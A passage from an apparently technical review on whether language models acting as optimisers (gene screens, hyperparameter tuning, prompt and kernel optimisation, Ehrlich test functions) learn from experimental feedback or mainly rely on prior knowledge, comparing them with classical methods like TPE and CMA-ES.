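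In the paper's own method, LLM-guided Nearest Neighbour sampling (LLMNN), the model only names five genes. A program then fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to each, based on embeddings built from biological data. With Claude 4 Sonnet and no written explanations, LLMNN averaged 90.7 hits over the five datasets, compared with 84.2 for Linear UCB on the same embeddings and 58.6 for the original agent with a gene-similarity tool. When a program picked the five genes at random, the average fell to 48.1, so the model's choices mattered a great deal. On three sets of molecules, Linear UCB beat this version of LLMNN on two.

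LLMNN's success doesn't show that the model learned from the results. The model does receive them, but the step that finds similar genes uses no scores, and a model with good prior knowledge could name good central genes without any feedback.

Later work has sometimes misdescribed this experiment by Gupta and colleagues. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) define the test by whether an agent's selections change, and write that shuffling the labels left them unchanged. But Gupta and colleagues counted hits, and two batches can contain the same number of hits while sharing few genes, so we can't tell from their table whether the models' selections changed.

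### A newer model on cell images

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) and got a different answer. They used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes so that software can measure thousands of visual features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The agent had to find "hits", which are genes whose removal significantly changes one chosen feature. It tested 100 of 7,975 genes per round for ten rounds, and only about 1% to 2% of the genes were hits. The researchers ran every method ten times on each of ten features. The table gives the average number of hits.

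| Results shown to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled | not tested | 18.4 |
| True | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits, and a Gaussian process that treated genes as similar if their proteins interact found 19.5. On all ten features, Sonnet 4.6 found more hits with true results than with shuffled results or no results. The gap between true results and no results grew over the rounds, as expected if the model was learning.

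On some features, shuffled results also made the model do worse than no results. On one of them, Sonnet 4.6 found 43.1 hits with true results, 17.0 with none and 12.5 with shuffled ones. Its written reasoning suggests that false hits led it to test genes from the wrong protein complexes. When a gene for one part of a complex was reported as a hit, the model tested genes for the other parts, which often have the same effect.

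The prompt made this kind of learning easier. It included a program-generated list of the five most common opening letters among the names of the hits, which helped because related genes often have similar names. It also told the model to look for untested genes with names like those of the hits. The experiment therefore shows that the model can learn from results with the help of this prompt, but it did not test how well the model would do with only a list of results.

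Sonnet 4.5 gained little from true results, but it may have learned something from them that it could not act on. With feedback in the prompt, 45% of the genes it proposed were real genes that this collection did not include, and the program replaced them with random ones. For Sonnet 4.6 the share was 9%. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model may also have had better biological knowledge and handled long prompts better, so they can't attribute the improvement to any one ability. They also used clean, precomputed results, and noisy laboratory measurements might reduce the benefit of feedback.

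### Hiding the hit labels

The effect is smaller in a much broader collection of experiments. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, assembled 1,389 CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to disturb many genes and record the effects. They tested methods on 20 recent screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. Their main score is enrichment, the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice.

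Edwards and colleagues removed the labels that marked each tested gene as a hit or a miss, instead of shuffling them. This consistently lowered the models' enrichment scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 4.71 to 4.38 (7%) and GLM-5.1 from 4.00 to 3.65 (9%). Random choice has an enrichment of 1, so both models kept about nine tenths of their advantage over it without being shown any outcomes. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the models do use feedback but rely mainly on prior knowledge.

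For comparison, the researchers trained a small network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes from feedback. Part of the training rewarded only hits beyond those that a version without the results would have found. On one screen, giving AssayFormer the labels from the first three rounds raised the number of hits in its fourth batch from 7 to 11.

AssayFormer reached an enrichment of 4.83 on its own, about the same as the best language model. Gemini was ahead in the early rounds and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started slowly and kept improving. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, enrichment rose to 5.67. These results are consistent with Gemini having strong prior knowledge but learning only a little from each new result.

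Edwards and colleagues also ran LLMNN and the most elaborate agent of Wainrib and colleagues on these screens. The two systems scored 2.39 and 2.76 respectively, well below Gemini or GLM with a plain prompt. The scores depend partly on the language model inside each system, but they suggest that a method tuned on one set of gene experiments may not work as well on others.

### Does the next proposal change?

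Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, measured proposals directly. The optimiser had to choose settings for retraining a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system such as a moving fluid develops over time. The network had learned one set of physical conditions and was being retrained on another. Each design had eight numerical settings, such as the learning rate, and four categorical ones, such as the type of optimiser used in training.

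DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose 20 designs in each of 36 runs. For every choice it produced three candidates, and a program took the one closest to the other two. The final network had a lower error than random search's network in all 36 runs, and lower than TPE's in 35.

The model had much of that lead before it saw any score. Its first design typically beat 91.7% of random designs for the same problem. TPE began with five random designs, and in several runs it was still improving when the budget ran out. On two of the problems, TPE was given five more evaluations and still trailed. The language model also had more information, because it saw a description of the physics and the training curves, while TPE saw only designs and scores.

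The description had a small but clear effect on the first design. When Chan and Mora Jimenez replaced the description of one equation with that of another but kept the actual task the same, the typical learning rate doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001. The other settings hardly changed.

To test the effect of the scores, they went back to points in the middle of finished runs, shuffled the validation scores among the designs tried so far and asked the model for its next design again. They measured how far the new proposal was from the original one:

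distance = (sum of changes in the eight numbers + number of categories that differ) ÷ 12.

Each number is first rescaled so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a new proposal changes one category and doubles the learning rate. The learning rate's allowed range spans a factor of 1,000 and is scaled logarithmically, so doubling the rate counts as 0.10. The category change counts as 1, so the distance is (0.10 + 1) ÷ 12, or about 0.092. Changing only the category gives 0.083.

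Shuffling the scores moved the next proposal by 0.085 more than a control did, or about one categorical choice. In the control, the researchers rewrote every score in scientific notation, for example 0.0129 as 1.29e-2, without changing its value. This changed more characters in the prompt than shuffling did, but it moved proposals no more than repeating the call did. Shuffling had the larger effect in all 18 runs the researchers examined.

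Shuffling also affected some settings more than others. The model changed the rollout length (how many steps ahead the network predicts during training) in 49.6% of proposals after a shuffle, compared with 14.4% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It changed the error measure in 40.4%, compared with 15.9%. It changed the optimiser only slightly more often, in 7.8% compared with 6.3%.

These results show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses the scores, but not that it uses them well. Chan and Mora Jimenez acknowledge that they did not show the response to be rational or to improve the final network. They never continued a search from a shuffled history, so they did not measure how much the false scores would have harmed it. The distance also does not show the direction of a change. A sensible optimiser should move towards the designs that now appear best, but a model that reacted erratically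 to any change in the scores could produce the same distance of 0.085.

### One recommendation or many

If a model learns from feedback, asking it again after each round should work better than asking once. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) compares the two on 36 sets of protein measurements. The language model, Opus 5, adjusts a small statistical model that predicts how well each protein variant works, and it picks the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. It does not propose proteins itself. Each search began with 96 measurements and added 96 more in each of six rounds, because a standard laboratory plate holds 96 samples.

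In one version, Opus 5 received a detailed report every round and could revise its choices. In the other, it recommended settings only in the first round, and the program kept those settings while retraining the predictor on new measurements. When the predictors ranked variants they had never seen, the rank correlation was about 0.53 with repeated feedback and 0.54 with one recommendation. The predictors were also almost equally good at picking out the best variants, with a difference of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

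Zeng and Luo claim only that they detected no advantage, not that none exists. For ranking, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.028 to a gain of 0.007 on a transformed scale of correlation, so a small benefit is still possible.

The starting settings could be improved, since a separate search over 120 configurations per dataset improved the ranking on 32 of the 36 datasets. Repetition added so little probably in part because the most useful advice was generic. In the first-round replies that the researchers reproduce, Opus 5 kept recommending stronger regularisation, a standard protection against fitting noise when data are scarce. Someone who knows statistics could give that advice before seeing any results.

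The feedback may also have been a poor guide. The program kept a change to the predictor only if it improved the ranking of variants already measured. When the model also chose which variants to measure, the measured variants became an unusual sample, and performance on them matched performance on unseen variants less closely. Opus 5 did help when a fixed rule chose the variants. With random measurement, its changes to the predictor clearly improved the ranking, though Zeng and Luo did not test whether one recommendation would have been enough in that case too.

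### Scores, errors and full records

A score shows how good a design was but not why. A language model can also read error messages and notes, so more detailed feedback might be easier for it to use. So far, the measured gains from extra detail are mostly small.

In the protein experiment, Zeng and Luo replaced the full diagnostic report with a single score. Ranking changed by only 0.0006, and the single-score version was slightly better at finding the top variants. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, made a similar comparison for an agent that rewrites a harness, the code around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. The agent's best harnesses averaged 0.611 when it saw complete records of every test run and 0.604 when it saw only scores. On the safety tests, which reward refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the figures were 0.781 and 0.754.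 Each task had only 50 test examples, so gaps of this size could easily be chance.

For each gene, Wainrib and colleagues' most elaborate agent received the ten visual features that the gene had changed most, as well as whether the gene was a hit. The agent also kept a list of hypotheses and marked each as active, weakened or abandoned. It averaged 31.4 hits, compared with 29.3 for the simpler agent. The researchers added the extra data and the list at the same time, so either could explain the gain.

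*FGSS-BO* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) isolates such a list somewhat better. Its system records hypotheses about which settings to change and uses them to guide Bayesian optimisation. The researchers shuffled the feedback that reached the hypotheses but left the true scores in the surrogate, which is also a language model (GPT-4o mini). True feedback gave a better average final result and shuffled feedback gave better average progress along the way, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Since the surrogate still had the correct history, this doesn't show that the system ignored its scores.

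Detailed feedback makes a large difference when it contains facts the model could not otherwise know. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran 1,750 searches in which a model improved a prompt or a short program. Some tasks had hidden rules, such as the exact names of the queues to which a company sends customer messages. On the queue task, prompts written by GPT-4.1-mini without feedback scored 0%. When the model saw four mistakes with their correct answers each round, and always edited the best prompt so far, accuracy rose to 92.5%. On a task about reading dates, its prompts already scored 100% without feedback.

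Yang and Shi found that keeping what earlier rounds had taught was more important than seeing more mistakes at once. They averaged accuracy over seven tasks:

| Feedback in each round | Rewriting the original each time | Editing the best version so far |
|---|---|---|
| First four mistakes | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| Four varied mistakes | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Summary of all mistakes, with answers | 78.9% | 92.8% |

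A summary of every mistake helped a good deal when the model had to start again from the original design. When it could build on its best version, four unsummarised mistakes were enough, because earlier corrections stayed in the text and the next four mistakes were new.

This works only if the model writes what it learns from the feedback into the prompt. On a task with twelve hidden labels for bank customers' questions, editing the best version of the prompt reached only 37.2% accuracy, and the final prompts contained fewer than half of the labels on average. When Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the model to copy every specific fact from the feedback into the prompt, accuracy rose to 85.6%.

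Feedback can also narrow a search too much. On a task that required code to read many time formats, GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.3% with no feedback and 56.2% when it repeatedly rewrote the original after seeing the same four mistakes. With feedback, it wrote code for the formats in the examples and dropped others it would otherwise have handled.

### Why the findings disagree

Chan and Mora Jimenez found that proposals respond to scores, and Gupta and colleagues found that the number of hits does not. Both can be true of the same model because the two studies measured different things. But Wainrib and colleagues also counted hits, so their disagreement with Gupta and colleagues needs another explanation.

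Model capability is a plausible explanation. Gupta and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and two small models with shuffled feedback, whereas Sonnet 4.6 is from 2026. Harris and Slivkins saw a similar improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5-mini in a simpler task. The comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 also suggests that capability matters, although the genes missing from the collection make it hard to interpret. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only modestly from hit labels and Opus 5 gained nothing detectable from repeated reports.

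The task matters at least as much. With the same prompt and budget, Sonnet 4.6 found 26.1 extra hits when shown true results for one visual feature and 1.5 for another. Wainrib and colleagues saw the largest gains where hits clustered in families of related genes, so the model could use one hit to find the next. Feedback helps less when hits are scattered or when the model could have named most of them without it.

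Budget does not fully explain the results. The models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment could react to results only four times, but Linear UCB learned from the same five rounds. Sonnet 4.6 could react nine times. Edwards and colleagues found a small effect with ten rounds of 100 genes, while Wainrib and colleagues found a large one with the same budget.

Gupta and colleagues have good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not learn much from its results, but their data cannot rule out that it learned a little. Sonnet 4.6 found 59% more hits with true results than with shuffled ones. A gain that large would have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 extra hits per dataset, and Gupta and colleagues could not have missed it. The 7% to 9% loss that Edwards and colleagues measured corresponds to only four or five hits. That would be hard to detect in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, where shuffled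 feedback beat true feedback by as much as six hits on a single dataset.

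## How much of the gain comes from what the model already knows?

If a model's advantage comes from what it knew before the search, its best designs should appear early, with little improvement afterwards. Researchers usually plot the best score found so far, which can make a good first guess look like good search.

### A good start and a good search

Suppose two methods test five designs each, and higher scores are better.

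| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, score | 88 | 85 | 87 | 84 | 86 |
| Method A, best so far | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Method B, score | 70 | 81 | 78 | 86 | 90 |
| Method B, best so far | 70 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 90 |

Method A leads for the first four evaluations, and its curve averages 88, compared with 81.6 for Method B. But Method A's first design was its best, and the four it tried afterwards were all worse. A best-so-far curve can't fall, so these four failures appear as a high, flat line. Method B gained 20 points by searching. Method A is still the better choice for someone who can run only four evaluations, but Method B is better with five.

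A method's final score is the score of its first design plus the improvement from searching. These improvements are hard to compare when the starting scores differ, because improving on a score of 88 is usually harder than improving on 70. One fair test is to give both methods the same first design. Another is to stop the model from using what it already knows, for example by hiding the names of the variables.

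### A default configuration's head start

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) gave both sides the same start. It used eight public datasets in table form, for tasks such as recognising spam. In each search, the optimiser chose one of four standard types of classifier and its hyperparameters. The objective was accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds on each dataset, and kept separate test data to check the final choices.

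The language model was Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It received the scored history and a description of the dataset, and proposed one configuration at a time. Before calling the model, the program evaluated a fixed default, a random forest of 100 trees (a classifier that combines many decision trees). Earlier systems of this kind also start from a default. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy found so far, in per cent, averaged over the 40 searches.

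| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default alone | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Default, then Claude Haiku | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

After one evaluation, the language model's run is two to five percentage points ahead, before the model has proposed any designs. The run starts from a sensible default, while TPE and Bayesian optimisation pick their first ten designs at random, so the early columns mostly compare that default with random draws. By the twelfth evaluation, Haiku's own proposals had added 0.40 points to the default, but they made no measurable difference on the separate test data (−0.01 points, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.19).

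Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default as its first design. Haiku led by 0.20 points after two evaluations. After five it was 0.09 points behind, which is within the noise, and after twelve it was 0.37 points behind.

The test results are weaker evidence about Haiku than they seem, because on seven of the eight datasets no optimiser clearly beat the default. The exception was vehicle, a four-class dataset on which the default scored 73.5% and Haiku 73.3%, while random search reached 82.4% and TPE 81.4%. Haiku kept proposing reasonable configurations close to the ones it already had, and it was still stuck when the researchers extended its budget to 40 evaluations.

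Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, did not get stuck. Both reached 82.0% on the vehicle dataset and averaged 89.9% in cross-validation after 12 proposals. Random search with the default averaged about 89.5% after 12 evaluations, an estimate we get by adding its 0.37-point lead over Haiku to Haiku's score. The claim that a model adds at most 0.4 points therefore holds for Haiku but not for every model. But the stronger models' advantage depends on the vehicle dataset, without which all seven models in the comparison tie on test accuracy.

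The final score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the first guess. Sonnet and Qwen both finished at 89.9%, but Sonnet's first proposal raised the average from 88.7% to 89.6%, and its next 11 added only 0.3 points. Qwen's first proposal reached 88.9%, and the rest added a full point.

### One large step, then small ones

The same early jump appears with a more capable agent. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, used Claude Opus 4.6, which could read training logs and error analyses as well as scores. In each round the agent proposed a change to the current design, and the program kept the change only if the validation score rose. The search stopped after two unsuccessful rounds in a row. Li ran it three times on each of four tasks:

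- writing rules that diagnose breast cancer from cell measurements
- choosing 16 settings for training an image classifier on the STL-10 dataset
- choosing 8 settings for adapting a small language model to judge whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2)
- choosing 12 settings for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict income from census data.

The table gives test results. The census scores are AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of people by income class.

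| Task | Starting design | Agent, mean of three runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer rules | 86.0% | 95.9% | 96.0%, standard decision tree |
| STL-10 | 84.5% | 85.2%, about 8 evaluations | 85.5%, random search, 30 evaluations |
| SST-2 | 89.5% | 92.4%, about 9 evaluations | 92.2%, TPE, 20 evaluations |
| Census income | 0.9297 | 0.9314, about 13 evaluations | 0.9317, CMA-ES, 50 evaluations |

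Most of the improvement came in the first round. On SST-2, that round raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 points, and the second added 0.3 to 0.5. The agent saw in the logs that the network was learning too slowly, so it raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001 and made other standard changes. It needed the logs to identify the problem but relied on prior knowledge for the fix. The starting design also had an obvious mistake, so the first gain was larger than it would have been from a good default.

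Two of the three STL-10 runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings. Even with only two options per setting, there would be 65,536 combinations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Both runs started from the same design, and the agent seems to have had a strong prior about how to improve it. The third run kept a different training algorithm and finished at 84.1%, slightly worse than the starting design.

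If the model always proposes similar designs, a cleverer rule for accepting them should make little difference. Li tested this on the census task with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design so that the search can leave a dead end. It reached 0.9313 with about 28 evaluations. Three parallel agents, each told to search in a different way, also reached 0.9313, with about 33 evaluations. The simple rule of keeping only improvements reached 0.9314 with 13. All of these searches settled on trees 5 to 7 levels deep, with moderate values for the other settings. The best configuration from CMA-ES was less conventional and lay in a region that no agent run tried. It had trees 8 levels deep, a very high threshold for splitting a branch and almost no penalty on large weights.

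Prior knowledge does not explain everything the agent did. Li also ran a version of OPRO that showed the model only past configurations and their scores. It averaged 0.9303. In all three runs, it left the setting that balances the two income classes close to 1, although one class is about three times as common as the other. The agent that could analyse its errors detected the imbalance and set the value between 3 and 4.

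The reported decimals overstate the precision of these comparisons. Li estimates that three runs per condition can't distinguish differences smaller than about 0.005, and scores on the census task span only 0.002 from the starting design to CMA-ES. The gaps to TPE on SST-2 and to random search on STL-10 are also too small to rank the methods. The data do support the claim that the agent reached similar scores with fewer evaluations. How many fewer is uncertain, because 20 and 50 evaluations were the budgets of TPE and CMA-ES, and either may have found its best design earlier. Li adds that the model may simply have reproduced memorised settings that work well on these well-known datasets.

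### Common and rare programming languages

If most of the gain comes from prior knowledge, a model should do worse on tasks that were rare in its training data. Redko and colleagues tested this on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). The goal was a kernel that gives correct results and runs fast.

The models wrote kernels in CUDA, the usual language for Nvidia's processors, and in TVM IR, an internal language of the TVM compiler that is much rarer in public code. Their predictions were less certain when writing TVM IR. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Average entropy was 1.7 times as high for TVM IR as for CUDA with gpt-oss-120b, and 1.6 times as high with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

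Each model had five rounds per kernel. In another call, the model suggested how to speed up a kernel that worked or diagnosed the error in one that failed. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kernels that compiled and gave correct results in the first and fifth rounds.

| Task | CUDA | TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard input sizes, single operations | 62 → 66 | 60 → 50 |
| Standard input sizes, combined operations | 43 → 73 | 44 → 35 |
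| Small inputs, single operations | 47 → 59 | 78 → 67 |
| Small inputs, combined operations | 35 → 56 | 77 → 49 |

Iteration made the CUDA kernels more reliable and the TVM IR kernels less reliable. With the other two models, the TVM IR figures also fell in every condition, and the CUDA figures rose in all but one. Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when the model knows the language well and can do harm when it doesn't.

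The tasks differed in more than the language, however. For CUDA, the model had to translate a program written in PyTorch, a Python library. Many first attempts failed, which left plenty of errors for the model to fix using feedback. For TVM IR, it received a correct but slow program and a guide to the syntax, and it was told to make at least one change in every round. This gave it many chances to break a working program. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot blame unfamiliarity alone because the tasks differed. The harm is also easy to limit by saving the best kernel so far, so that it isn't lost when a later edit fails.

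### Standard and unusual input sizes

The second test kept the language fixed and changed the size of the inputs. A standard task might multiply a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 4,096 one. In the small version, the matrices were 128 × 512 and 512 × 256. The classical competitor was MetaSchedule, TVM's tuner. It makes random changes to a kernel, uses a surrogate model to predict which versions will be fast, times the most promising ones and updates the surrogate with the results.

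On standard sizes, the language models writing TVM IR did about as well as MetaSchedule. On small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Redko and colleagues suggest that the models' default choices suit common sizes, while MetaSchedule has no such defaults and adapts to whatever it measures.

To look at those habits directly, they asked two models for CUDA kernels at ten input sizes. Regardless of size, the models kept using the same few values for settings such as the number of threads (parts of the work that run at the same time). Adding an instruction to optimise for the stated size had no measurable effect. On one large input, a kernel with the usual 256 threads took 1.76 times as long as one with 1,024.

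But this habit doesn't explain well why MetaSchedule succeeded on small inputs. In the same test, the usual settings lost at most 3% on the smallest inputs, and the large losses were on large inputs. The two experiments used different languages, so the habit may do more harm in TVM IR, but it is still unclear why the models lost on small inputs.

In a further experiment, Redko and colleagues removed the need to write correct code by fixing the kernel and letting gpt-oss-120b and TPE choose only its numerical settings. Each had 50 evaluations on 18 tasks, and TPE found the faster settings on 14 of them. On average, the model's best kernels were slower than TPE's by 8% for matrix multiplication and 23% for softmax, an operation that turns scores into probabilities. For softmax, 84% of the model's proposals for the number of threads fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of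 TPE's. With 50 evaluations available, each needing little compute, TPE's wider search was more useful than the model's knowledge of typical settings.

### Six evaluations against a fixed design

Prior knowledge should help most when very few evaluations are allowed. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested language models on designing vibration energy harvesters, small devices that turn vibration into electricity for sensors without batteries. The harvester is a thin beam that bends as its base shakes. A design specifies six numbers, such as the beam's length and the weight at its tip. A formula-based simulator computes the power output and checks limits on stress, movement and frequency.

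In the search task, a model starts from a given design and may use the simulator up to six times. Its score is the final design's power divided by that of a known valid design, or 0 if the final design is invalid. The table compares the best of the 12 models with other methods.

| Method | Evaluations allowed | Valid final designs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 6 | 27% | 0.099 |
| CMA-ES | 40 | 58% | 0.305 |
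| Fixed heuristic | 0 | 100% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 96% | 0.390 |

All 12 models scored higher than CMA-ES with six evaluations, but this is a very weak baseline. Su and colleagues ran CMA-ES in batches of eight, and it updates its distribution only after a full batch, so its six evaluations were in effect random draws.

The fixed heuristic is a stronger comparison. It uses a valid design derived from the engineering literature, without running the simulator. Only Gemini beat it. The other 11 models scored between 0.107 and 0.241, so an engineer would have done better on average with the heuristic than with any of those models. Like the random forest in the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, the heuristic contains prior knowledge that people supplied.

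Small gaps between the rows are unreliable because the rows cover different numbers of tasks. Su and colleagues ran CMA-ES with six evaluations on 156 tasks and with forty evaluations on 64, while the other two rows cover all 208. Gemini scored 0.402 on those 64 tasks, so easier tasks don't explain its lead over the forty-evaluation CMA-ES search.

Only 26% of Gemini's first designs were valid, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 30%, but 96% of its final designs were valid, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini used 2.6 evaluations on average. Its advantage came from making far better use of the simulator's feedback, which listed the limits a design broke and by how much. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can improve a design through feedback, at least when the feedback explains what is wrong.

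However, the score depends mainly on finding a valid design, and a search could stop as soon as it found one. Dividing each mean score by the share of valid designs gives the average quality of the valid ones. By this measure, Gemini reached 0.41 and CMA-ES with forty evaluations reached 0.53. A longer numerical search therefore seems able to find more powerful designs than a model that stops early, although CMA-ES may have succeeded mainly on the easier tasks.

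### When a good start is worth more than good search

Someone who needs a good design doesn't mind whether it came from memory or from search. A good starting design saves the evaluations that another method would need to match it. In the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, TPE needed five evaluations to match the default's 88.7%. The default therefore saves four minutes if each evaluation takes a minute, or eight days if each takes two days.

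In Chan and Mora Jimenez's experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first proposal was typically better than 91.7% of random designs. Random search needs about 12 draws on average to beat a proposal that good, and a laboratory that can test only five random designs has a 35% chance of beating it.

Prior knowledge can also prevent failures. In Li's STL-10 experiment, 60% of the configurations tried by random search and 33% of those tried by SMAC, a Bayesian optimisation program, produced a classifier with less than 15% accuracy. None of the agent's roughly 25 configurations did. Avoiding such failures may matter more than a slightly better final score when each one wastes a week of computing or a batch of rare material.

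Rodrigues and colleagues recommend giving a classical optimiser a sensible default to start from. If someone has already published one, using it is easier than asking a language model for a starting design. A model is more useful when a problem has no established default but resembles problems people have written about, because it can turn a description into a reasonable first design. It helps least when the best design is unconventional, like the one CMA-ES found on the census task.

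In a long search, the model can propose the first few designs, and a method that learns from scores can continue from there. This combination worked well in the gene experiments of Edwards and colleagues. The right time to switch depends on the problem. Haiku had almost stopped improving after two proposals, whereas Qwen3.7-max was still gaining after its first, so a fixed rule such as "ask the model once" would have suited Haiku but made the switch too early for Qwen3.7-max.

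## Why do models propose invalid designs, and does training cure it?

Prior knowledge usually gives a model a plausible first design, but that design can still break a rule. In the tests by Su and colleagues, most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first energy harvester designs were invalid, although each was just six numbers. Proteins, molecules and programs have many more parts, and one wrong part can make the whole design worthless.

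### Why hard rules are difficult for a text generator

A language model writes a design one token at a time. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* that the model can't easily revise a token once it has written it, whereas a classical solver can go back when it reaches a dead end. A model that reasons before answering can draft and correct its design, but every element of its final answer still has to be right.

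Small error rates therefore add up, because one error can invalidate a whole design, just as one missing bracket stops a program from running. Suppose a rule applies to each pair of neighbouring elements, and a model gets each pair right 99% of the time. A sequence of 32 elements has 31 such pairs, so it is valid with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%. For 128 elements, the probability is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%.

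Some rules also link positions that are far apart. SMILES, a common way to write molecules as text, represents benzene as c1ccccc1. The first 1 opens a ring of atoms and the second closes it. If the model leaves out the second, the string doesn't describe a molecule, even though each symbol looks normal beside its neighbours. In a large molecule, dozens of symbols may separate the two digits.

### Ehrlich functions

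Laboratory tests of new proteins can take months. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ehrlich functions as a fast substitute for these tests. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) used these functions to test language models. A program generates each function at random, so the model cannot have memorised its solution.

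A design is a sequence of L symbols from a fixed alphabet. Two things determine its score:

- **Transitions.** A table lists which symbols may directly follow which. A sequence with even one banned transition is invalid, much as a protein that does not fold is useless whatever else it contains.
- **Motifs.** A motif is a set of k symbols that must appear in order at fixed distances from one another, anywhere in the sequence. Motifs stand for the few amino acids that must sit in the right places for an antibody to grip its target.

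With c motifs, the function is

f(x) = h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_c(x) if x is valid, and −∞ if it is not.

Each hᵢ(x) is the share of motif i that the sequence contains, at whichever starting position gives the best match. If nᵢ of its k symbols are in place there, then

hᵢ(x) = ⌊q × nᵢ ÷ k⌋ ÷ q,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The number q sets how fine the steps are. With q = k, every additional correct symbol raises hᵢ. With q = 1, hᵢ stays at 0 until the whole motif is in place. The best possible score is 1, so regret is 1 − f(x).

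A small example uses the alphabet A, B, C, D and sequences of eight symbols. The banned transitions are A→B, B→D and D→A. Motif 1 is an A with a D three places later, and motif 2 is a B with a C three places later. Both q and k are 2.

| Sequence | Motif 1 | Motif 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAACCCC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AAADBBBB | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AAADBBBC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AAADDDDD | 1 | 0 | 0 |
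| AAADBABC | 1 | 1 | invalid (A→B) |

The fourth sequence has a complete first motif but contains neither B nor C, so the product is 0. The last sequence differs from the best one in a single symbol, which belongs to neither motif. Both motifs are still complete, but the change creates a banned transition, which makes the design invalid.

Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight symbols, 16,897 (about 26%) are valid. With the same three bans, only about 0.26% of 32-symbol sequences would be valid. An optimiser that starts from random designs, as many classical methods do, would therefore learn almost nothing from its first evaluations.

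Even among valid designs, the scores can give little guidance. Stanton and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm on functions with four motifs of eight symbols and varied q. The algorithm made almost no progress with q = 2, where up to four specific symbols might have to change together before the score rose, but it typically changed only one or two at a time.

To check whether Ehrlich functions resemble real biology, Chen, Stanton and colleagues ranked 64 variants of a genetic algorithm on two of the functions and on three sets of biological measurements. The rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.89, so variants that do well on the Ehrlich functions tend to do well on the biological data too. However, the two functions used sequences of only four and eight symbols, and the agreement may be weaker for the longer sequences used to test language models.

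### A prompting test from January 2025

In January 2025, Chen, Stanton and colleagues tried two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, on a function whose sequences were 32 symbols long, drawn from an alphabet of 32, with four motifs of four symbols each. In the prompt, they gave the models the complete transition table, the motifs with their spacings, the scoring rule and a few scored examples, and told them to work out a sequence without writing code.

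With eight samples, o1's lowest regret was 0.9375, a best score of 1/16. Gemini found a perfect solution, with a regret of 0. Most outputs were invalid or had a regret close to 1.

The prompt stated all the rules, so this was a puzzle that needed planning across the whole sequence rather than black-box optimisation. The motifs, as given in the prompt, span 6, 7, 7 and 16 positions, 36 in total, so a perfect sequence of length 32 has to interleave them. Eight samples are too few to estimate how often either model would succeed, and both models are now old.

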